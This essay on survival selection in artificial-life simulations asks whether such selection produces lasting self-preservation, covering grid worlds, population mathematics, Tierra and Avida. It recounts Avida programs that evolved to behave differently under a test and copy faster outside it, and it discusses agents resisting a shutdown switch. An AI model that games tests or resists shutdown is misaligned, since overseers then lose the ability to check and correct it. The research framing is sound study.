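# Survival-based selection in artificial life, and whether it produces lasting self-preservation

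## Worlds in which agents persist only by getting food and avoiding death

Artificial life is a field that studies living processes by imitating them, usually in software and sometimes in robots or chemicals. In many of its simulations, agents (programs that sense their surroundings and respond) share a world that contains food or some other source of energy. Agents persist or leave descendants only if they get enough energy and are not killed by other agents. Such a world is a survival-selection environment. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) traces attempts to produce evolution inside a computer back to the late 1940s, when John von Neumann began to design machines that could build copies of themselves. Von Neumann left energy and the gathering of raw materials out of his design. Later worlds included both, so their agents could starve.

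### One agent's life and its energy budget

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid of 100 by 100 squares that holds plants and up to 2,500 agents. At each time step, an agent receives a view of the 11 by 11 squares around it, showing plants, other agents, which of those agents are infants, and which are its own offspring. A neural network turns this view into a probability for each of seven actions: moving forward, turning left, turning right, eating, reproducing, feeding a neighbour and doing nothing. The network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, and its output depends on a set of numerical weights. The agent then picks one action at random according to the probabilities. This rule for turning observations into actions is called the agent's policy.

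Every step also changes the agent's energy budget, the running account of what it has gained and spent. In general form the rule is

E(t+1) = E(t) + food eaten − cost of living − cost of action

where E(t) is the energy at step t, and the agent dies when E ≤ 0. In this particular world an agent starts with 65 units. Living costs 0.1 per step and any action other than idling costs a further 1.0. A plant yields 20. An agent may reproduce once it is 100 steps old and has at least 85 units, provided the grid has room, and doing so costs it 30. (Death comes here when energy falls below zero, not at zero, which makes little difference.) The table follows an invented life under these rules.

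| Steps | What the agent does | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | begins life | 65.0 |
| 1–10 | moves ten times | 54.0 |
| 11 | eats a plant | 72.9 |
| 12–19 | moves eight times | 64.1 |
| 20 | eats a plant | 83.0 |
| 21–100 | idles | 75.0 |
| 101–105 | moves five times | 69.5 |
| 106 | eats a plant | 88.4 |
| 107 | reproduces | 57.3 |
| 108–159 | moves 52 times, finds nothing | 0.1 |
| 160 | moves once more and dies | −1.0 |

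One plant provides enough energy for about 18 steps of activity, so an active agent that eats less often than that draws down its reserve. An agent that moves at every step from the start and finds no food dies on its sixtieth step. An agent that only idles lasts 650 steps, but because it never eats, it never reaches the energy level of 85 needed to reproduce.

Other designers keep the rule but vary what drains an agent's supply and by how much. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where language models play the agents, moving takes 2 units, staying put takes 1 and reproducing takes 150. In Polyworld, a simulated ecology of foragers with evolving neural networks, neural activity uses energy too, as *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) explains. *OpenLife* (2026) has no grid. Each call to a language model reduces an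 agent's account, and the designers treat an empty account as death. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by solving jobs, and one that runs out can still return if another agent donates energy to it.

Agents can have an energy budget without being selected for survival. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), agents with larger neural networks use more energy, which lowers their score, but no agent can starve, and every agent acts for the full trial. The design deliberately avoids a problem in an earlier study by Hallauer and Nitschke, where running out of energy shortened agents' lives. Agents exempt from energy use therefore had more time at the task, which made the comparison unfair.

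### When dying amounts to selection

Starvation alone does not improve a population. If every agent on the grid had the same weights, which ones died would be a matter of chance, and the survivors would be no better at foraging than the agents that died.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in that success. The grid world meets all three. Taylor-Davies and colleagues start it with 2,000 agents whose weights are random. Some of these networks steer towards plants more often than others, and the agents that have them reach 85 units more often. Each offspring gets a copy of its parent's weights with small random numbers added. The inherited information, here the list of weights, is the genome, and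 a random change made in copying is a mutation. A generation is one round of parents and offspring, although generations overlap in this world because the experimenters never clear the grid and start again. The weights stay fixed during an agent's life, so an agent whose network ignores plants will ignore them until it dies, and any improvement takes place in the population.

In biology, an agent's fitness is its expected contribution of descendants to later generations. In engineered evolution, the word also means a score that the experimenter assigns, and the two can differ.

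Lewontin's conditions do not include scarcity. He points out that two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Taylor, by contrast, lists competition for limited resources among the basic processes of evolution. The disagreement matters little for simulated worlds, because scarcity does not create selection, but it strongly influences which traits selection favours. Philosophers have also found exceptions to Lewontin's conditions, several of which are collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. For instance, a population can evolve when its variants leave equal numbers of offspring on average but one of them breeds twice as fast. A population at a stable mixture of types can also satisfy the conditions without changing.

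The conditions in the Energy Society are sufficient to distinguish selection from attrition. Its agents can attempt a job, donate or idle, but they can't reproduce, so an agent that runs out of energy drops out without affecting what a next generation inherits.

### Survival as filter, as reward and as precondition

Survival can play different roles in worlds that look alike. In the grid world, it acts as a filter. Nobody scores the agents, but those that die early leave fewer copies. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) uses a similar design, with a survival floor that no selection operator maximises or minimises.

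Survival can instead be the reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent's policy by trial and error to increase its total reward, a numerical signal. *Neural MMO* (2019), a game world for many learning agents, gives each agent a reward of 1 for every time step it stays alive. Evolution can also reward survival. In one experiment in *DXNN Platform* (2010), simulated robots start with 1,000 energy points, and at death each foraging robot receives a fitness equal to its points for time alive plus the number of plants it has eaten. Whether survival is a filter or a reward therefore depends on whether the designer has written it into the score, not on whether the agents evolve or learn.

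Survival can also be a precondition for reward without being rewarded itself. Suppose an engineer rewards a robot only for each piece of rubbish it collects. A robot with a flat battery collects no rubbish, so a policy that earns much reward has to include trips to the charger. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a softer version, in which food raises an agent's energy without giving reward, and low energy makes its actions weaker or less predictable. The agent's reward comes from internal signals, such as the discovery of regularities it can learn to predict. The proposed experiment would test whether such an agent nevertheless comes to keep its energy steady.

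This distinction affects what an experiment can show. If agents are rewarded for surviving, self-preserving behaviour shows only that the learning algorithm works, because the designer specified that goal. How the agents survive may still be surprising, including where they go and whom they attack. An instruction can also specify the goal. The Energy Society's prompt states that survival is the language-model agents' primary motivation. The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* live under a similar budget but are given no survival objective, so the same cautious behaviour would be more informative coming from them.

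Even when survival is the only filter, it matters which behaviours the designers built in at the start. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev gave every agent in the first population the same three instincts: to eat or approach grass, to mate with a neighbour, and to jump away when neighbours stood on both sides. Agents without any internal signal of need later followed three rules. Eating and mating were among the original instincts, and only the third rule, to rest when nothing was in view, had evolved. Selection preserved the search for food, which is a real result, but the designers had supplied that behaviour.

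### Behaviour, goals, and what would count as lasting

Self-preserving behaviour is any observable action that lowers an agent's chance of ending, whatever causes it. Self-preservation as a goal is an internal preference for continuing to exist that guides action in new situations. The grid-world agent has the behaviour, since it eats and eating keeps it alive. But its network receives a view of plants and other agents with no reading of the agent's own energy, so the same view gives the same action probabilities whether the agent has two units left or two hundred. The network therefore cannot have acquired a concern for the agent's reserves.

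Burtsev and colleagues built agents that live on a line of 900 cells. Two inputs to each agent's network depend on its energy R. The motivation to find food is (R₀ − R)/R₀, or zero if R exceeds R₀, the level the designers treat as optimal. The motivation to mate is R divided by half of R₀, up to a maximum of 1. An agent with a tenth of the optimal energy therefore has a food motivation of 0.9 and a mating motivation of 0.2. In the first population the weights on these inputs were zero, so the inputs had no effect. Over the generations the agents evolved a two-level scheme of control, in which they suppressed mating and looked for food at low energy and sought mates at high energy. When grass appeared in a cell with probability 1 in 200 per step, the population with the inputs survived and a population without them died out. At 1 in 2,000 both died out, and at 1 in 20 both survived, though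 the one with the inputs grew larger.

The paper calls this purposeful behaviour, and in a modest sense it is, because what an agent does depends on an internal measure of what it needs. But a thermostat also acts on an internal reading, and it is doubtful that the agents have a goal in the stricter sense. The designers supplied the signal and its formula, and only the agents' use of it evolved. The agents also faced the same few choices throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would protect its energy in a situation its ancestors had never met. A better test would be to let an agent learn what an unfamiliar threat does, such as a switch that ends it, and then observe whether the agent avoids it, even though no ancestor had died that way and no reward had ever depended on it.

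*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a control for a similar problem. An agent may follow prey because moving things interest it, not because it is short of energy. The control compares prey with stationary food and also switches off the effect of energy on the agent's actions. If the agent still pursues prey as before when energy no longer affects its actions, the pursuit was not regulating energy, even if it looked like hunger.

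A trait is entrenched if it persists when the pressure that produced it is removed, or when training pushes against it. The second test is stronger, as an example in Lewontin's paper helps to show. He recounts test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA copy themselves. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. Resistance then gave no advantage but also no handicap, and such a trait can linger for a long time because nothing opposes it. Self-preserving behaviour that persists after starvation ends might be lingering in the same way. It would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment if the behaviour also withstood training that rewarded agents for letting themselves be switched off.

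Carry-over occurs when a trait shaped in one environment or task appears in another. A behavior that once kept an agent alive can carry over even if self-preservation does not. For example, a grid-world forager moved to a world where the plants are poisonous may keep eating them, even though eating them now kills it. Entrenchment does not guarantee carry-over, since a habit may resist every attempt to train it away in its original environment and have no counterpart in another.

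The question is whether pressure to survive reliably produces self-preservation that is entrenched in this sense, or only behaviour that fits the world where it arose. A further question is whether any such disposition would carry over to capable AI systems.

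## What natural selection favours: surviving descendants, not long lives

Selection removes policies that kill an agent before it reproduces, but it favours longer survival only when that leads to more descendants. The grid-world agent that only idles outlives many of its neighbours but leaves no offspring. How much longer survival increases an agent's number of descendants depends partly on the simulation's rule for removing agents when the world fills up.

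### Two ways to count descendants

Suppose an experimenter counts a population once per step. Let s be the chance that an agent present at one count is still there at the next, and let b be the average number of offspring it adds in between that live to be counted. A population of N agents then becomes sN + bN, so at every step it grows by the factor

λ = s + b

The same two numbers give an agent's expected lifetime offspring, R0. A newborn is present at its first count for certain, at the next with probability s, at the one after that with probability s², and so on. These add up to 1/(1 − s) counts on average, with b offspring following each, so

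R0 = b/(1 − s)

Now take a cautious type, which avoids danger and breeds slowly, and a reckless type, which does the opposite.

| | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving a step, s | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Counted offspring per step, b | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Average life in steps, 1/(1 − s) | 10 | 1.7 |
| Growth factor, λ | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Lifetime offspring, R0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

Either measure shows whether a type can grow, because λ exceeds 1 exactly when R0 does. But here the reckless type has the higher λ despite its lower R0, and in a world with room for everyone, the type with the higher λ does better. If the types start in equal numbers, after 20 steps the cautious type has multiplied by 2.7 and the reckless type by 38, so reckless agents outnumber cautious ones by about 14 to 1. The average reckless agent dies sooner and has fewer offspring, but it has them early, and they soon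 have offspring of their own.

Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, isolates the effect of reproductive timing by comparing two strategies in which every individual lives two seasons and has two young. Individuals following strategy A have one in each season, and those following strategy B have both in the second. If each strategy starts with one newborn, A has 144 individuals and B has 32 after ten seasons. After thirty, A has about 2.2 million and B has about 33,000.

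Because λ is the sum of survival and reproduction, a gain in one can offset an equal loss in the other. Raising s from 0 to 1 turns an agent that dies after one step into an immortal one, but adds no more to λ than one extra counted offspring per step. *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result* (Gleeson, 1987) recounts how the biologist Lamont Cole reached this conclusion in 1954 for annual species that become perennial. Offspring are counted only if they live to the next count, so if one newborn in ten does, an agent needs ten extra births per step to match immortality. Caution in adults is therefore most valuable where few of the young survive.

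### What happens when the world is full

No simulation can let a population grow without limit, so the designer caps it or lets the food supply limit it. Suppose first that the program culls all agents at the same rate, newborns included. If a share c survives, the growth factors become 1.05c and 1.20c. Their ratio is unchanged, so the reckless type still wins.

Suppose instead that the program removes no established agents and admits only a share f of newborns. The growth factor is now s + fb. When the reckless type fills the world, its numbers hold steady at f = 0.75, since 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1. A few cautious agents introduced into that world have a growth factor of 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 1.0125, so they increase. In a world full of cautious agents, f settles at 0.67, and the number of reckless newcomers falls by about 7% per step. The cautious type wins whether it starts out rare or common,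 as its higher R0 predicts.

A designer might also cull only established agents and admit every newborn. That rule favours the reckless type by a wide margin, because it reduces the cautious type's one advantage, which is surviving for a long time. The table shows the harshest version of each rule that each type could withstand.

| Rule when the world is full | Growth factor | Cautious type holds steady at | Reckless type holds steady at | Winner |
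|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cull everyone equally, sparing a share c | c(s + b) | c = 0.95 | c = 0.83 | Reckless |
| Turn away newborns, admitting a share f | s + fb | f = 0.67 | f = 0.75 | Cautious |
| Cull established agents only, sparing a share g | gs + b | g = 0.94 | g = 0.50 | Reckless |

In each row, the type that can hold its numbers at the lower share wins. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize*, call this a pessimisation principle, because evolution drives the quality of the environment down to the lowest level that any available type can endure. They define fitness as the growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment that the resident population creates. This also explains how biologists could once write both that selection maximises R0 and that R0 must equal 1 in a stable population. Selection maximises R0 as measured in an empty world, which is 1.5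 for the cautious type. Once that type has filled the world, crowding holds its R0 at 1.5 × 0.67 = 1.

So the designer's choice of removal rule affects how much caution evolves, even if the food, the predators and the agents' abilities stay the same. In the grid world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, an agent can reproduce only if there is room. This limits births and, taken alone, favours cautious agents. Tierra, a world of self-replicating programs, instead removes existing programs from a queue, roughly oldest first. Differences in the behaviour that evolved in two such worlds can therefore be partly due to their removal rules.

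The length of a run also affects which type selection appears to favour. If the two types start in equal numbers and grow freely for 20 steps before the limit on newborns applies, the reckless type enters the crowded period with a lead of 14 to 1. The cautious type then needs roughly 170 more steps to catch up. An experimenter who stopped at step 50 would find the reckless type still ahead and report that the world selects for recklessness.

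### When a single measure works

Which measure applies depends on the form of density dependence, the effect of crowding on survival or reproduction. Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific about Density Dependence*, studied populations that had settled at a steady size. They gave three conditions under which the evolutionarily stable life history, the one that no rare alternative can invade, also maximises a relatively simple function.

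According to Baldini, lifetime offspring can be used to predict what selection favours only if crowding reduces fertility, survival to reproductive age, or both, by the same multiplier for every strategy and every reproductive age. Zero population growth is not enough, although textbooks and influential papers have often treated it as sufficient. If crowding instead raises the death rate equally at all ages, selection favours the same strategy as it would without crowding. The two-type example follows this pattern, because "turn away newborns" meets Baldini's conditions and "cull everyone equally" does not.

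The error can reverse a prediction. Baldini reanalysed Kaplan and colleagues' well-known model of how humans came to mature late and live long. The model implied that a more dangerous environment favours earlier maturity and less investment in staying alive. When crowding raised mortality at all ages, Baldini found that danger favoured later maturity and more investment in survival for every set of parameter values he tried. When crowding lowered fertility instead, danger favoured earlier maturity but more investment in survival. These are numerical results for particular functions, so they refute the general claim but don't establish a new one.

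There may also be no measure that selection maximises. The table above uses one number for how crowded the world is, but in a richer world one type might suffer mainly from hunger and another mainly from attack, and each type might change the amount of both. In a 2008 paper, also titled *When does evolution optimize*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann concluded that pure optimisation works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. Few worlds in which agents eat, fight and crowd one another are likely to meet that condition.

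### Selection on survival weakens with age

The cautious type has the same chance of surviving each step at any age, but the value of surviving a step still falls as it gets older. Most agents die before they are old, so a mutation that acts only late in life affects few of them. In a growing population, late offspring also count for less, for the same reason that strategy B lost to strategy A.

If two mutations raise survival by the same small percentage, one during an agent's first step and the other *a* steps later, the later mutation has (s/λ)^*a* times the effect of the earlier one on the population's growth. In an uncrowded world, s/λ is 0.9/1.05 = 0.86 for the cautious type, so selection on survival falls to 21% of its original strength after ten steps. For the reckless type, s/λ is 0.4/1.20 = 0.33, and selection falls to 4% after three steps.

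W. D. Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, showed that a given effect on mortality always matters at least as much to selection when it comes earlier in life. He used a model with constant mortality, like the one here, to argue that this holds for every conceivable organism. He made this result the basis for a theory that senescence, the decline of survival and fertility with age, is inevitable.

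Selection on survival reaches zero after an agent's last contribution to its offspring. If agents could not reproduce after step 20, one that walked into a predator at step 21 would leave as many descendants as one that kept away, and selection could not tell their networks apart. The last contribution need not be a birth. A parent in the grid world can feed its young, so its survival still matters while they depend on it. (Help to other relatives can count as well, under a rule also due to Hamilton that a later section explains.)

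Natural selection can favour early reproduction at the expense of later survival. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, natural selection, and the evolution of senescence*, considered genes that help at one age and harm at another, and argued that whether selection favours them depends on the timing of the two effects as well as their size. A gene that increases the number of offspring in early adulthood can spread even if it kills its carriers later.

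Baudisch (2005), in *Hamilton's indicators of the force of selection*, disputes the argument that ageing is inevitable because selection weakens with age. Hamilton's measures of selection fall with age, but she shows that other ways of describing a mutation's effect give measures that can rise. For example, suppose the death rate rises steeply with age and a mutation cuts it by a tenth at a given age. The mutation saves more lives among the old than among the same number of young, which can offset the smaller number of offspring the old have left to produce. However the mutation's effect is described, selection still does not favour survival that can add no descendants.

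An old agent in a simulation need not behave recklessly, because caution late in life can be a by-product of caution early on. The grid-world network does not receive the agent's age as an input, so a tendency to move towards food that evolved because it helps young agents will also operate in old ones, even though selection acts only weakly at that age.

### Whether danger selects for longer lives

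Williams predicted that higher adult mortality leads to faster senescence, because a durable body is wasted on an animal that a predator will soon eat. By this reasoning, a more dangerous world should produce less durable agents, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Biologists have argued about Williams's prediction ever since. de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about crowding.

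Their simplest example compares imaginary bats and mice that have five young at each breeding attempt. A bat has a 60% chance of surviving to each attempt and a mouse 20%. Some animals of each species can breed only once and others twice. The second attempt raises the growth rate, λ, by 17% in both species. It adds 60% to a bat's lifetime offspring and only 20% to a mouse's, but the bats' numbers also grow three times as fast, so being born one attempt later shrinks a bat's share of the future population by a factor three times as large as a mouse's. These two effects cancel. Without crowding, then, the level of danger makes no difference to selection for a longer life.

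De Vries and colleagues then simulated ten ways of limiting a population. In each, a slow type that never aged competed with a fast type that aged but could have more young. The researchers raised the death rate from causes unrelated to age and asked how many young the slow type needed to win.

- Where crowding reduced everyone's survival equally (three rules), the answer did not change with the level of danger.
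- Where crowding reduced births or kept the young from establishing themselves (four rules), danger raised the number, as Williams predicted.
- Where crowding killed adults and spared the young (three rules), danger lowered the number, so a riskier world made it easier for the type that never aged to win.

The last result makes sense because, when crowding kills mainly the old, a high death rate from other causes reduces their share of all deaths and improves their prospects relative to those of the young.

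The slow and fast types faced the same background risk and could do nothing about it. Selection works differently when an agent's own traits affect whether danger kills it. De Vries and colleagues cite salmon populations in which bears catch mainly fish that are already declining, and heavy predation is associated with slower ageing. A simulated predator would likewise select for attention if it caught only inattentive agents, but not if it struck at random. Random predation might strengthen, weaken or have no effect on selection for a long life, depending on the removal rule.

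### Lifespan as an outcome in AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Bagic, Šajina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which the user fixes the age of maturity but lifespan evolves. Each individual has a genome of ones and zeros that determines its chances of surviving and reproducing at each age. The individuals have no senses and make no decisions, so the simulator can show how selection shapes survival at each age, but not self-preserving behaviour.

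Starvation begins when the population exceeds the number the environment can support. In one version, the excess individuals die at once. In the other, the shortage affects every individual, and each one's chance of surviving falls as (1 − m)^t, where m is its susceptibility and t is the number of consecutive steps of shortage. By default, neither genes nor age affects who starves, which is close to the equal cull described earlier, but a user can make older individuals more likely to starve.

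Bagic and colleagues began with populations that did not age and ran 100 simulations for three million steps. Ageing was visible after 250 generations and had reached a stable pattern by generation 20,000. Mortality from genetic causes stayed low and flat until maturity, then rose, and levelled off in late life. This fits Hamilton's account, in which selection against death is at full strength until maturity, while all of an individual's reproduction lies ahead, and weakens afterwards as less reproduction remains. Populations evolved to similar states whether they began with high or low mortality.

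The researchers also replayed a fruit-fly experiment that Michael Rose published in 1984. They evolved one population in which individuals could reproduce only until day 14. In a second population from the same stock, individuals could reproduce until day 50, and eggs laid later had a better chance of entering the next generation. After about 50 generations, the second population had longer median and maximum lifespans. Selection had lengthened life because individuals that survived past day 14 could now keep producing offspring.

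Bagic and colleagues then moved both populations to a world with overlapping generations and limited food. The survival curves became almost identical, differing slightly among the very old, because hunger killed most individuals before their inherited capacity for a long life could matter. The researchers conclude that such longevity is unlikely to evolve in the wild. Their run supports this only indirectly, because it measured how the evolved populations fared in the new world, not how lifespan evolved there.

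## Self-replicating programs in Tierra and Avida

Individuals in AEGIS inherit their chances of surviving and reproducing but take no actions. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), each individual is a computer program that has to copy itself. Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program by hand, and its descendants mutated. The simulator did not use a score to choose which programs to copy, so survival acted only as a filter.

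### How Tierra works

Ray set aside a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies part of this memory and has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns executing instructions. Ray compares processor time to energy and memory to living space, but a Tierran program can't starve, because it gets its turn whether or not it has done anything useful. Programs compete to make more copies in the time they get, and for the memory to hold those copies.

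The programs use a machine language that exists only inside the simulation. Ray argued that programs that evolved in a real computer's language might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate. Also, almost any random change breaks a program in an ordinary machine language. Ray's language has only 32 instructions, and its programs refer to places in memory by pattern instead of by number. Two instructions do nothing except serve as marks, written here as 0 and 1. When a processor reaches a jump instruction followed by the marks 0001, it searches outwards for the nearest 1110 and continues from there.

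A program reproduces in four steps.

1. It finds the marks at its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It obtains a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The copy gets its own processor, and the parent returns to the second step.

A program can write only to its own block and to the block where it is building a copy, but it can read and execute its neighbours' code.

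Variation comes mainly from copying errors. The simulator flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3 to 8 per cent of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error. It also flips a random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed and occasionally makes an instruction give a slightly wrong result.

Death comes from a routine that Ray called the reaper, which starts to remove programs when memory is about 80 per cent full. Newborn programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper takes the program at the top. A program that makes an error generally moves up a place, and one that succeeds at either of two difficult instructions generally moves down. Even so, older programs are more likely to die. Ray told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware publication, that without the reaper the programs would live forever and leave no room for births.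 (They would not quite be immortal, since the random bit flips would destroy each of them in the end.)

Of the removal rules compared earlier, Tierra's reaper is most like the one that culls established agents and admits every newborn. That rule favoured the type that bred fast and died young, so Tierra should select mainly for rapid copying.

### Parasites, resistance and cheats

Ray called his first program the ancestor. It is 80 instructions long and can only copy itself. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 instructions in total, some 375 programs fill the memory and the reaper starts removing programs. At first, most programs reproduce only once before they die.

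Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In Ray's example, a single bit flips in the ancestor's copying code. This changes the mark 1100, which labels the start of that code, into 1110, which labels the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its own length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions to its offspring, which lacks the copying code. The offspring's processor searches the surrounding memory for the missing mark. If an intact program is close enough, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, the processor finds the mark there and executes the neighbour's code. The 45-instruction program can then reproduce by copying little more than half as many instructions as its host.

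A parasite competes with its host for space but does not harm it directly. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail. Each failure counts as an error, and errors make the reaper kill a parasite sooner. Hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

The parasite's advantage also depended on how Ray shared out processor time. The length of a program's turn is proportional to its size raised to a power the experimenter chooses. At a power of 0, every program gets the same time, which favours short ones. At a power of 1, size makes no difference, and above 1, long programs do better. Ray examined the ecology of parasites in detail only under settings that favour short programs. In long runs at the neutral setting, programs of 400 to 800 instructions quite abruptly replaced those of around 80.

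Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, but it persisted indefinitely alongside the ancestor. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that Tierran programs escape exploitation when their marks no longer match those of the parasites. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live alongside the resistant type, but fourteen other 51-instruction programs could not invade it.

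Other programs, called hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processors to copy their own code. Ray's example is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor enters the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code loads the hyper-parasite's position and length into the processor instead of sending it back. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

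The programs that remained were close relatives, and a 61-instruction type spread among them. It could reproduce only next to its own kind, because each program relied on a neighbour's closing mark to return its processor to the right place. Finally, 27-instruction cheats appeared that lodged between two such neighbours and captured the processor as it passed. According to Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the whole sequence took a billion executed instructions.

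Ray also reports large gains in efficiency. The smallest replicator had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles per copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, he found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, and that had doubled its share of processor time.

Tierra produced limited forms of attack and defence as well as faster copying. No program could overwrite another, so an attack could only exploit another program's code or take over its processor, and a defence could only prevent that. Taylor points out that the language limited what could evolve, because it let programs search, read and execute their neighbours' code and do little else. Each run also eventually settled into a state in which new variants made no difference to reproduction.

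### What avoiding death means for a program

A Tierran program has no plans, and its search for marks is the closest it comes to sensing, but its code still affects how soon it dies. A program delays the reaper by making few errors and succeeding at the difficult instructions, and it does both largely because its copying routine works. This meets the definition of self-preserving behaviour. But the same behaviour also produces offspring, so Tierra provides no way to distinguish a disposition to survive from a disposition to reproduce.

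Resistance to parasites doesn't obviously lengthen a program's life either. A parasite harms its host only by competing with it, so resistance mainly protects the share of memory held by the host's descendants.

Some traits protect a program's design when it is copied without benefiting the program itself. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which evolving programs accumulated code that had no effect on what they did. A random mutation was then more likely to hit this code than anything important, so more offspring worked. In another system, where the mutation rate could evolve, selection reduced it to zero. That helped in the short run, because most mutations are harmful, but it ended adaptation.

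Two of Ray's populations died out because they lacked such protection. Their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the mutation rate stayed the same. At the usual rates, a copy of that length contains 0.3 to 1.4 errors on average, and Ray suspects that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

### Private memory and paid tasks in Avida

Ofria, Brown and Adami developed Avida in 1993, inspired by Tierra. Each program in Avida has a private memory, which prevents it from using another program's code as Tierra's parasites did. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues explain in *Computational Life* (2024) that a program in Avida reproduces by allocating new memory, writing its code there and then splitting in two. Each program occupies one cell of a two-dimensional grid, and its offspring normally goes into a nearby cell, overwriting any program already there.

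Under this arrangement, a program typically dies when a neighbour's offspring replaces it, and nothing the program computes can prevent this. Its code can survive only if it has already copied itself. As in Tierra, the removal rule favours programs that copy themselves quickly.

Unlike Tierra, Avida also gives extra processor time to programs that output certain logical functions of the numbers they receive as input, so those programs can copy themselves sooner. The designers choose which functions to reward. Taylor describes a version with nine, of increasing difficulty. The hardest, EQU, tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues in which about half of the populations evolved EQU, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Several lineages reached it through mutations that were harmful when they occurred, and in two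 cases such a mutation halved the program's fitness.

Survival is still a filter in Avida, but the designers' payments for another kind of work strongly affect who passes through it. The result in the EQU experiment was faster copying, without attack or defence, since computing EQU neither harms a neighbour nor protects the program that does it. (Later sections return to Avida for experiments on self-sacrifice and on the loss of unused functions.)

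### Programs that stopped copying under test

Ofria once set out to study how Avida's programs cope with a high mutation rate. Programs could benefit from performing rewarded tasks, which sped up their copying, or from becoming robust to harmful mutations. He wanted to observe robustness on its own, so he tried to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents did and left the others in the population.

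Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, as Ofria intended, and then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly outside it.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the ordinary environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because programs now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still be rewarded for the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage during the run and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

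Ordinary selection is enough to explain all this. The test deleted only programs that copied themselves quickly during the test. A mutant that was fast everywhere failed, and one that was slow everywhere passed but gained no advantage. A mutant that was slow only on the test's inputs passed and then out-reproduced the rest. Avida's programs already read their inputs to perform tasks, so mutation only had to connect an existing input to the copying routine. More generally, if a trait helps individuals reproduce in the ordinary environment, a test removes those that show it, and individuals can respond to some difference between the two settings, selection will tend to favour individuals that show the trait everywhere except in the test.

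Lehman and colleagues compare the programs to animals "playing dead" in front of a predator. The comparison fits the outcome, but the case is no evidence of an intention to deceive. Mutants that failed the test left no descendants, and those that passed had code that made them halt in response to certain numbers. No program learned that it was being tested or changed its behaviour after others had failed. Nothing suggests that the code represented an examiner, deletion, or the program's own future. An agent that did represent these things might behave in exactly the same way, so behaviour alone can't distinguish the two kinds of agent.

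The case is also an anecdote, one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions for a collection of results that had surprised the researchers involved. It shows that a test can select for this behaviour even in very simple programs, but not how often that happens.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written replicator, whereas Agüera y Arcas and colleagues began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran the joined code, which could rewrite itself, and separated the two halves. The experiment had no fitness score, and the number of programs never changed. A program disappeared only when code overwrote it.

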